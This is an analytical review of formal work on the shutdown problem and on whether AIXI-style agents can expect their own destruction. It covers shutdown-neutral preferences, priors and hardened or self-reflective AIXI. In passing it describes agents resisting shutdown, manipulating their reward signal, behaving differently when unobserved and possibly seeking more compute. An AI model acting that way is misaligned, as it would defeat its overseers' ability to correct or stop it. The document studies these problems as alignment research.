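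If destruction counted as early shutdown, this rule would accept the gamble in the one per cent example. Suppose the safe action also carries a tiny risk of destruction, so that both lengths are possible whichever action the agent takes. The two actions are equally good if the computer is destroyed, but if it survives, the risky action yields 10 and the safe one yields 1. The agent ignores the probabilities of the lengths and chooses the risky action, just as if it had dropped the outcome of destruction and rescaled the remaining probabilities. Thornley compares his agents to expected utility maximisers who are certain that they cannot affect their chance of shutdown.

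Thornley avoids this result by defining shutdown narrowly, as receiving a specific signal. A falling weight sends no such signal, so the agent's life can be the same length whether the weight crushes the computer or misses it. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road or wait, and shutdown will come at step 5 in either case. Crossing immediately gives it an even chance of utility 1 at each of four steps or 0 at all of them, for an average of 2. Waiting uses up one step and yields 3, so the robot waits. If we treat the one per cent example the same way and give the wrecked machine a utility of 0, the risky action is worth 0.1 and the agent refuses it. His agents do not compare shutdown times, but they still need an ordinary utility for destruction.

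The best-known objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose an agent to a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the agent has the improved long trajectory. It has no preference between that and the short one, so it may accept a swap. It may then swap the short one for the original long one for the same reason, and end up with a trajectory it considers worse than the one it started with. Critics conclude that a capable agent would complete its preferences to protect itself.

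Thornley replies that the agent can use *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and keeping to it, so it refuses the final swap after giving up the improved trajectory. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's preferences depend on the past. He answers that an engineer only needs to know that resolute choice is possible. He also points out that Neutrality+ ranks any options that share the same set of possible lengths, so his agents would have complete preferences over the options they actually face.

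This shows that an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to lose money if training can make it keep to its plans. Thornley acknowledges a related problem that is harder to dismiss, which is that his agents also violate *independence*, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and money pumps exist for such agents too. He replies that changing its own preferences would probably be difficult for an agent and have drawbacks, and that people would probably notice. These are predictions about future systems that his theorems don't establish.

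The agents can also be reckless. Thornley describes an agent that can earn $1 by working, with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99 per cent chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Theft earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals, although work would earn $100 on average and theft only $3. Thornley replies that people could still shut the agent down and retrain it to treat theft as bad.

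In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the loss of performance has no upper limit. He discusses experiments from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), in which agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. In his own example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An agent trained to be neutral presses it half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps.

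The trained agents scored close to the maximum on a measure of usefulness. But that measure compares the coins collected with the most available in a game of the same length, so coins lost by ending early don't lower the score. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. Thorstad is right that the agents lose some usefulness in this ordinary sense. Whether that loss is justified depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and he thinks the existing arguments and experiments don't settle this.

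### Utilities over percepts and utilities over the world

So far, destruction in the one per cent example has been a single outcome with a single value. Whether that is adequate depends on what the utility function assigns values to.

AIXI's utility depends only on its percepts. De Blanc notes that this is an advantage because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the rest of the model changes. A reward of 1 means the same thing after an agent switches to quantum physics. The agent can also evaluate every hypothesis that predicts percepts, including a program with nothing recognisable as a room or a computer.

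A utility function over percepts must give the same value to any two worlds that produce the same percepts. Suppose a building is on fire, and the agent can put the fire out only by dropping a weight on a valve beside its computer. The weight will also crush the computer. The agent's percepts end at the same point whether or not the valve opens, so success and failure produce the same percept history and get the same value. Designers can make stopping more or less attractive in general, but they cannot make the agent prefer the world in which the fire goes out.

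A utility function over the world can do this if the agent's model contains the relevant states. It might assign 10 to "fire out, computer crushed", 0 to "fire burning, computer crushed" and 1 to "fire burning, computer intact". If the valve opens half the time, dropping the weight has an expected utility of 5 and holding it has a utility of 1, so the agent drops the weight and its computer is crushed. The utility of destruction here depends on what the world is like afterwards.

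De Blanc prefers this kind of utility function for a more general reason. People build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent may learn to manipulate the signal, as in Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Designers could try to write a utility function that infers from percepts whether the fire is burning, but it would contain its own world model and would still have no data from after the computer broke.

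A drawback of defining a utility function over the world is that it has to identify the fire in whatever model the agent uses. AIXI's hypotheses may represent the building in very different ways, or not at all. De Blanc's translation works on small models with the same percepts, but he says it isn't computationally feasible for large ones. If the function can identify neither a fire nor a computer in a hypothesis, the expected-utility formula is again missing a value.

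For a task that ends when the machine does, such as keeping the weight in front of the camera, a utility function over percepts with an explicit value for stopping is simpler and good enough. If the results must outlast the machine, the designer needs a utility function over the world, because the differences that matter may appear only after the last percept.

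## Whether the agent can come to expect its own destruction

The utility of destruction, however low, has little effect on an agent that considers destruction almost impossible. If an agent's computer has always worked, its prior and how it learns determine whether it can come to expect that a falling weight would end its percepts.

### The length of a program that stops

Bensinger argues that a simplicity prior makes it almost impossible for AIXI to expect its own destruction. He claims that for any program that prints AIXI's percepts so far and then halts, or prints a special death symbol forever, at least one shorter program prints the same percepts and then continues with more of the same. The longer program needs an extra rule that isn't required to explain anything AIXI has seen. He concludes that if the death symbol is 2, AIXI will never strongly expect it after seeing only 0s and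 1s.

Bensinger's argument depends on how much longer the halting program is than its rival, because AIXI adds up the predictions of every program that fits the history, not just the shortest. If the extra rule takes 10 bits, the halting program has 1/1,024 of its rival's weight. If the rule takes only one bit, the halting program has half its rival's weight, and the agent has to give an ending substantial probability. Nothing the agent has observed can change either ratio, because both programs fit the history equally well.

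Xia, the defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, offers the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4. A good predictor might well expect a 2 next and then 0s forever, although it has never seen a 0. Bensinger replies that moving from 2 to 0 is a mild change, whereas an ending would be like finding the word "pineapple" in a list of numbers. Xia answers that expecting endless 0s would be enough to make the agent careful. In the shorter version of the dialogue, Bensinger accepts this but says that no real agent's history is so tidy. By the time the agent reaches a cliff, its memories are complicated, and in them every run of 0s has given way to a 1 and every punishment has ended. He compares the agent to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast and must then estimate the probability that the next attempt will end the universe.

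A physical law can make the difference in length small or reverse it. Suppose the agent has watched lamps, clocks and other computers stop when their batteries ran out. A program that predicts those percepts well will contain a law that a device works only while its battery has charge. If 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 are readings from the agent's own battery, the law already covers what happens when the charge reaches zero, and exempting the agent's computer would take extra code.

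Bensinger denies that AIXI could learn from such cases. He argues that people see others die and draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes themselves, but AIXI doesn't regard itself as a member of any such class. This seems too strong, because the program only has to treat the box that supplies the percepts like the other boxes in the room. One of his critics made the same point about brains, arguing that a model in which other agents resemble you is shorter than one in which they are completely alien.

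What the program prints after the simulated computer stops depends on how it identifies the percepts. If it prints the voltage at a certain pin at fixed intervals, it will keep printing 0s. But if the real computer reads signals at irregular times, then to get the percepts right the program has to run its simulation until the computer next reads a signal, print that signal and repeat. Once the simulated computer loses power, it reads nothing more, so the program runs forever without printing. It needs no halt instruction or extra bits to stop printing. A program that kept printing would need a time limit on the wait, which would make it longer.

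Bensinger also claims, more generally, that for every program that describes the world in physical terms, there are simpler ones that match its account of the past and then predict something unphysical. He doesn't prove this, and the waiting program makes it doubtful as a general rule. His argument is strongest for a history without batteries, breakdowns or irregular signals, where only an arbitrary extra rule could make a program stop.

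### What an agent learns from surviving

Martin and colleagues examine how AIXI's estimate of its own risk of death changes with experience. They call an environment *risky* if the chance of death is above zero after at least one history, and *safe* otherwise.

Their Theorem 9 shows that in a safe, computable environment, AIXI's estimated probability of death tends to zero whatever actions it takes. This happens because its prediction for each percept approaches the true probability. The true probabilities add up to 1, so in the limit AIXI's predictions do too, which leaves no probability for death.

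Theorem 10 compares a risky environment $\mu$ with its normalised version $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which never ends. If both are in the hypothesis class, the agent's belief in $\mu$ relative to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ never rises, and it falls each time the agent survives a risk. Normalisation divides the probability of each percept by $1-L_\mu$, the probability that any percept comes at all. Each percept is therefore more probable under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ by exactly that factor, and after $t$ cycles

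$$\frac{w_\mu(h)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h)} \;=\; \frac{w_\mu}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}}\;\prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-L_\mu(h_{<k}a_k)\bigr),$$

where the weights on the right are the prior ones and $h_{<k}$ is the history before cycle $k$.

For example, suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it is in an environment that kills it with probability 1/2 at every step, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a safe environment with the same percepts. The odds that it is in the dangerous environment start at 99:1 and halve with each step it survives. After ten steps they are 99:1,024, so the agent's belief in the dangerous environment is 99/1,123, or about 9 per cent.

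| Steps survived | Chance of surviving so long in the dangerous environment | Belief in the dangerous environment | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 76% | 38% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0.009% | 0.005% |

Martin and colleagues call this an *observation selection effect*. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the dangerous environment, and the agent cannot learn from that. The agent's reasoning is sound, although they find the result counterintuitive. If 99,000 such agents start in the dangerous environment and 1,000 in the safe one, about 97 of the first group and all of the second are still running after ten steps. About 9 per cent of survivors are therefore in the dangerous environment, so a survivor that puts its chance of being there at 9 per cent is right about survivors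 in general.

The belief is a problem for a designer who knows the environment is dangerous. An agent that has survived there estimates a 4.4 per cent risk of being destroyed at the next step when the real risk is 50 per cent, so it will accept gambles that a better-informed agent would refuse. Its error grows with each risk it survives.

### "With probability 1" when almost every history ends

Theorem 11 extends the result to the limit. If the true environment is computable and risky, then for any sequence of actions AIXI's estimated probability of death tends to zero "with $\mu$-probability 1". The proof shows that the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ sum to at most $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$, where $K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. Because this infinite sum is finite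 and its terms are non-negative, the terms must shrink to zero, so AIXI's predictions converge to those of an environment in which it never dies. Martin and colleagues note that this theorem, unlike the other two, depends on AIXI's simplicity prior.

The phrase "with $\mu$-probability 1" is hard to interpret. In the environment that kills the agent with probability 1/2 at each step, the agent survives $n$ steps with probability $2^{-n}$, so the set of all endless histories has probability zero. A limit as time goes to infinity exists only on an endless history. If the theorem means that the estimate tends to zero on a set of endless histories that has probability 1, it is false here, because no such set exists.

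It could instead mean that the endless histories on which the estimate does not vanish have probability zero. This is true, but in the same environment the endless histories on which it does vanish also have probability zero.

That weaker claim is more informative when the agent has some chance of surviving forever. Suppose the risk is 1/4 at the first step and halves at each later step. The agent then survives forever with a probability of about 58 per cent. But the true risk also tends to zero, so the agent's belief is correct. The same holds in general because, by Lévy's extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, an agent whose risks add up to infinity will die with probability 1. So on almost every endless history, the risks have a finite sum and therefore shrink to zero. On this reading, the theorem doesn't describe survivors whose beliefs are wrong in the limit.

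Martin and colleagues seem to intend something stronger, since they write that the estimate vanishes whatever the true risk is. Their proof supports this if the probability is taken under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ instead of $\mu$. One step replaces an average under $\mu$ with a larger one under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, and the rest of the proof uses only $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. Under this reading, the theorem describes an imaginary agent that receives the percepts of the risky environment and never dies. For an agent that can die, the table above is more informative, because it gives both the size of the error after a given number of steps and the chance of surviving that long.

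### The cliff

An agent's confidence grows only when it survives risks, so it can continue to believe in a danger that it avoids. In an example by Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and another, jumping off a cliff, is certain to kill the agent. An agent that takes only the safe action never runs a risk, so every factor in the product is 1 and its belief that the cliff is deadly does not change. Martin and colleagues write that "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal".

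The example explains how such a belief can last, but not how the agent could acquire it. If the agent initially assigns a low enough probability to the cliff being deadly, it might jump in the first cycle. Normalisation is also undefined after a certainly fatal action, so the comparison needs a different, safe environment that supplies a percept after the jump.

Beliefs about untried actions can also be wrong and last just as long. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of the others. The paper constructs a "dogmatic" prior, under which any departure from a chosen computable policy very probably leads to hell, meaning a reward of 0 forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the reward it expects from it stays well above zero, and never discovers that there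 is no hell. If the chosen policy is to hold the weight up forever, the computer survives because the agent wrongly expects hell if it lets go. The policy could equally be to release the weight at once, if the agent expects enough reward afterwards.

The same freedom lets a designer build in the correct expectation that releasing the weight will destroy the agent. According to a lemma in that paper, mixing any environment in AIXI's class into a universal prior gives another universal prior. The designer can therefore add an environment that matches AIXI's original mixture until the agent releases the weight and returns no percepts afterwards. This environment gets 95 per cent of the new prior, and the original mixture gets the other 5 per cent. The two make the same predictions for as long as the agent holds on, so experience never changes their relative probabilities. From the first cycle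 onwards, the agent assigns at least a 95 per cent chance that releasing the weight will end its percepts. It is still an AIXI agent because its new prior is universal, so the complexity argument cannot hold for every version of AIXI.

A designer can easily write such an environment when one action identifies the danger, but a richer world requires a rule that recognises deadly histories. Xia similarly proposes deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards follow a percept string that programmers recognise as a sign of imminent death. Bensinger asks whether the programmers would have to work out in advance every sequence of camera pixels that might come just before the agent's destruction.

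Xia also suggests starting the agent in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Bensinger expects this false belief to spread to the agent's other beliefs. If the agent is too frightened to test the belief, it may become afraid of other things as well, and if it does test it, it will find that the hell was only a chamber its designers had built.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

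Defenders of AIXI reply that irreversible mistakes are a problem for every learner. Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which is fatal, and no information about which. Whatever rule it follows, it will die in one of two equally simple environments, or half the time in each if it chooses at random. Anything it could learn later would come too late to help. An agent that knows its mind is a physical computer faces the same problem.

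A comment on *failures of an embodied aixi*, a post on LessWrong, considers an AIXItl agent whose outputs can rewrite its own source code. The commenter expects the agent to replace itself almost immediately with something useless, because it starts without a good model of self-modification. But any agent that starts without detailed information about its environment would have this problem.

Designers can supply the missing information through the prior, as in the 95 per cent example, or through supervision. They can also use a signal such as pain, which warns the agent while the harm is still slight. Hutter has argued that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself, since people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly got along fine. One critic answered that those people had pain to protect them. People who can't feel pain blind themselves, lose limbs to untreated sores, or jump off roofs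 to impress their friends. Another critic added that belief in heaven made suicide attractive enough for the early Church to need an explicit ban.

These replies weaken the analogy considerably, because if pain and prohibitions kept people safe, their survival is poor evidence that a Cartesian learner would work out the danger for itself. Wyeth agreed that building in something like pain seems wise. Otherwise, he wrote, engineers would have to protect the agent until it knew enough to look after its own hardware.

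### Teaching by punishment

Hutter suggests training AIXI by having a person watch it and press a reward button when it does the right thing. Xia adapts this to anvils by having the trainer lower the reward a little as the agent starts to lift one. Bensinger objects that a single act can be fatal. Training an agent to stay away from cliffs is easy if it is meant to cure cancer, but much harder if it is meant to rescue mountain climbers. He then raises three more objections.

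One objection is that the agent would learn what its programmers consider deadly rather than what is deadly. It would ignore an exotic threat that they wouldn't notice, because it would correctly predict no punishment. Xia answers that AIXI generalises extremely well, so after eight deadly things that hurt more as they came closer, it would expect the same of a ninth. But if people administer the punishment by pressing a button, a good predictor will generalise about when they press it.

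Sensors in the machine's casing are a better answer. When a commenter doubted that anyone could explain to AIXI what its body is, Wyeth replied that nobody needs to. Sensors on a robot's body can send pain signals as part of the reward, and the agent can learn from these signals long before it understands them. Such sensors would also respond to dangers nobody had foreseen, as long as they caused some heat or pressure before serious damage.

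Bensinger's next objection is that small, temporary punishments may be worth risking. If the agent suspects that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, it may jump to find out. Suppose that the agent earns 0.9 per cycle by holding the weight and expects to lose one cycle's reward if it lets go. It assigns probability $q$ to earning 1 in every later cycle after the release, and otherwise expects to earn 0.9 again. If each cycle counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the later cycles together count 99 times as much as the present one. Releasing the weight loses 0.9 now and gains $0.1 \times 99 = 9.9$ if the higher reward follows, so the agent releases it when $q$ is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With the halving discount used for the arm so far, the later cycles together count only as much as the present one, so the agent could gain at most 0.1 and never releases the weight.

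Xia proposes punishments that grow steeply towards the edge, so that the agent expects a very large but bounded punishment if it falls. Bensinger thinks this expected punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn, and that fear of it might dominate everything the agent does. He also finds it odd to rely on tricking an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that will never come. One critic asked in return where the hypothesis of treasure in a lava pit would come from, and how it would outweigh every other hypothesis. This amounts to asking whether $q$ in the calculation above could reach 9 per cent, and neither side gives an estimate.

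The remaining objection is that the agent will notice that punishment comes only when somebody's hand is near the button, and will suspect that the cliff edge is harmless when nobody is there. If it can test this, it will find that it was right. This is a serious objection to a hand-operated button, but not to sensors in the casing, which work whether or not anyone is watching.

Even when training of this kind succeeds, the agent learns to avoid fatal actions without expecting them to destroy it. Xia considers this understanding unnecessary if the behaviour is right. But the agent needs it to judge whether a fatal action is worth taking, as when only a weight that crushes its computer can put out the fire.

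Xia also proposes letting the agent experience harmless damage. For example, an engineer might put a magnet on a fuse and let the agent see its right arm slow down. Bensinger replies that this will teach the agent little about tampering that makes it forget that it happened. A later modification of AIXI addresses a related problem, in which the agent's record contains an action it never chose.

### An AIXI that recomputes its own actions

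*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) calls the modified agent *hardened AIXI*, by analogy with electronics hardened against radiation. Wyeth and Hutter invented it after finding that they had assumed different things about what AIXI does when its history contains actions it would not have chosen.

AIXI's definition doesn't specify what the agent does after a history containing an action it would not have chosen, because an optimal policy never produces such a history. In the usual extension, the agent takes the recorded history as given and acts as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the game's rules. Similarly, if an electrode makes the agent's arm drop when the agent had computed "raise", the history records only "lower", and the agent learns nothing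 about electrodes.

Hardened AIXI works differently.

1. Fix a rule for breaking ties, so that AIXI's policy $\pi$ returns exactly one action for every history.
2. Apply $\pi$ to the empty history, and call the result $a^*_1$.
3. Apply $\pi$ to the history consisting of $a^*_1$ and the first percept the agent actually received, and call the result $a^*_2$. Continue up to the present, so that $a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$.
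4. Take the action $a^*_t$, and ignore the record of which actions came out.

If an engineer puts a magnet on the circuit in cycle 3, the agent can still find out the circuit's output, as long as its camera shows the arm.

| Cycle | Recomputed action | Arm on camera | Magnet | Action in ordinary AIXI's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | raise | goes up | no | raise |
| 2 | raise | stays up | no | raise |
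| 3 | raise | goes down | yes | lower |
| 4 | raise | goes up | no | raise |

In ordinary AIXI's history, the arm does what the action specifies in every cycle. Hardened AIXI's model has to account for the arm going down after "raise" in cycle 3, and one short explanation is that the magnet interferes with the circuit.

Wyeth thinks such an agent would not come to see itself as a passive observer, even though the physics of the computer produces the arm's movements whether or not anyone tampers. The outputs of a computer running AIXI are very hard to predict from physics, and no program in AIXI's class models that computer exactly. But the recomputed actions predict the arm's movements perfectly whenever the machine works properly. The hypothesis that the agent's choices move the arm therefore gains weight in normal conditions, and the agent treats the magnet as an exception.

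### What the theorem proves

Let $f$ describe the tampering. Given the actions that have come out so far and the percepts, $f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a_i, e_{<i})$ is the probability that action $a'_i$ comes out when the agent has chosen $a_i$. For any environment $\mu$, we can build the tampering into a new environment $\mu_f$, which takes the chosen action, alters it according to $f$ and then responds as $\mu$ would:

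$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a_i,\, e_{<i}).$$

Wyeth's theorem compares hardened AIXI, with its actions altered by $f$, in the environment $\mu$ with ordinary AIXI, left alone, in the environment $\mu_f$. Any sequence of percepts has the same probability in both cases:

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}e_{1:t}) \;=\; \mu_f^{\,\pi}(a^*_{1:t}e_{1:t}).$$

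Here $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the hardened policy, $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ is that policy with its actions altered by $f$, and a policy written above an environment means the two interact. The left side sums the probabilities of all the action sequences that might have come out. The proof is short because hardened AIXI computes its choices from the percepts alone, so the chosen actions $a^*$ are the same on both sides.

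For example, suppose tampering turns "raise" into "lower" one time in ten, and a raised arm brings the weight into view nine times in ten. Hardened AIXI chooses "raise" in the first cycle and sees the weight with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Ordinary AIXI in the new environment sees it with the same probability, because that environment alters the action in the same way. Because percepts and rewards have the same probabilities for both agents, their expected reward is also the same.

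Wyeth takes this to mean that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any tampering that a program can compute. "Optimally" here means only that, by the theorem, hardened AIXI does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI would in $\mu_f$, an unknown environment that has the tampering as an ordinary feature. Ordinary AIXI can still make a fatal mistake in $\mu_f$ through ignorance, as it can in any environment with irreversible mistakes.

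The step from magnets to anvils is informal. Wyeth supposes that engineers have built a very good approximation of AIXI. Before giving it powerful actuators, they show it plenty of data about the world and harmlessly tamper with its hardware. It should then favour environments in which the tampering follows from the same physics as everything else, because these need little extra code. In such environments, an anvil falling on its computer would probably corrupt its actions permanently, perhaps with no further reward, so the agent would strongly prefer not to drop one.

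This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish how short those programs are or how much tampering the agent needs to experience. It also doesn't show that the agent would infer from a magnet changing one action that a weight would stop all of them. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* says only that the redefinition "may patch" the problem in practice, which seems the right level of confidence.

Even a firm expectation of permanent corruption would not protect the computer if the reward favoured a weight that stays on the floor.

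The agent also doesn't expect its destruction in the full sense. Wyeth concedes that it can't literally believe its choices depend on its hardware. It expects to go on choosing actions that no longer have any effect. When asked about the end of the percept stream, he said it was unclear whether AIXI would expect the loss of its body to cause this, though he thought it would under some conditions.

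### Objections and later versions

One commenter on the proposal accepted that an approximate AIXI could learn which actions reduce its computing power. But the commenter doubted that it could predict the effect of large upgrades, because predicting what a version of itself ten times as intelligent would achieve requires abilities it doesn't yet have. Wyeth thought this was a good point and left open whether hardened AIXI would seek more computing power. He suggested that an approximation that had just gained computing power might regard its earlier, worse choices as corrupted and conclude that computing power prevents corruption, but he has not been able to prove this.

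In his later work, Wyeth illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI plans its actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

A more radical remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as joint AIXI does. Without further changes, this can impair its learning. Wyeth and Hutter prove that even in the simplest possible case, where each percept copies the action before it, the joint mixture never settles on this rule for some sequences of actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions. Normalising the mixture lets it learn any deterministic environment whose percepts never end, whatever actions the agent takes, but it also removes the possibility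 that the sequence of actions and percepts stops.

Wyeth's *self-reflective AIXI* avoids the difficulty by using a reflective oracle. It chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones. Once it has seen itself misbehave in radioactive rooms, it can predict that it will do so again, without recomputing its past choices. It handles some kinds of tampering differently from hardened AIXI. If something always swaps two actions, hardened AIXI can learn to choose the opposite of the one it wants, while self-reflective AIXI still selects the action it wants performed.

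An agent that predicts its own behaviour may also fail to trust itself. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, the agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim. If the agent isn't sure that it would swim, it may stay on the shore and never find out, just as the agent at the cliff never tests whether jumping is fatal. An agent that planned its whole route in advance would trust itself to swim, but it couldn't account for anything that might corrupt its later actions.

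Wyeth proposed a theorem that, in a deterministic environment, self-reflective AIXI does almost as well as possible if it starts with enough trust in itself. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.
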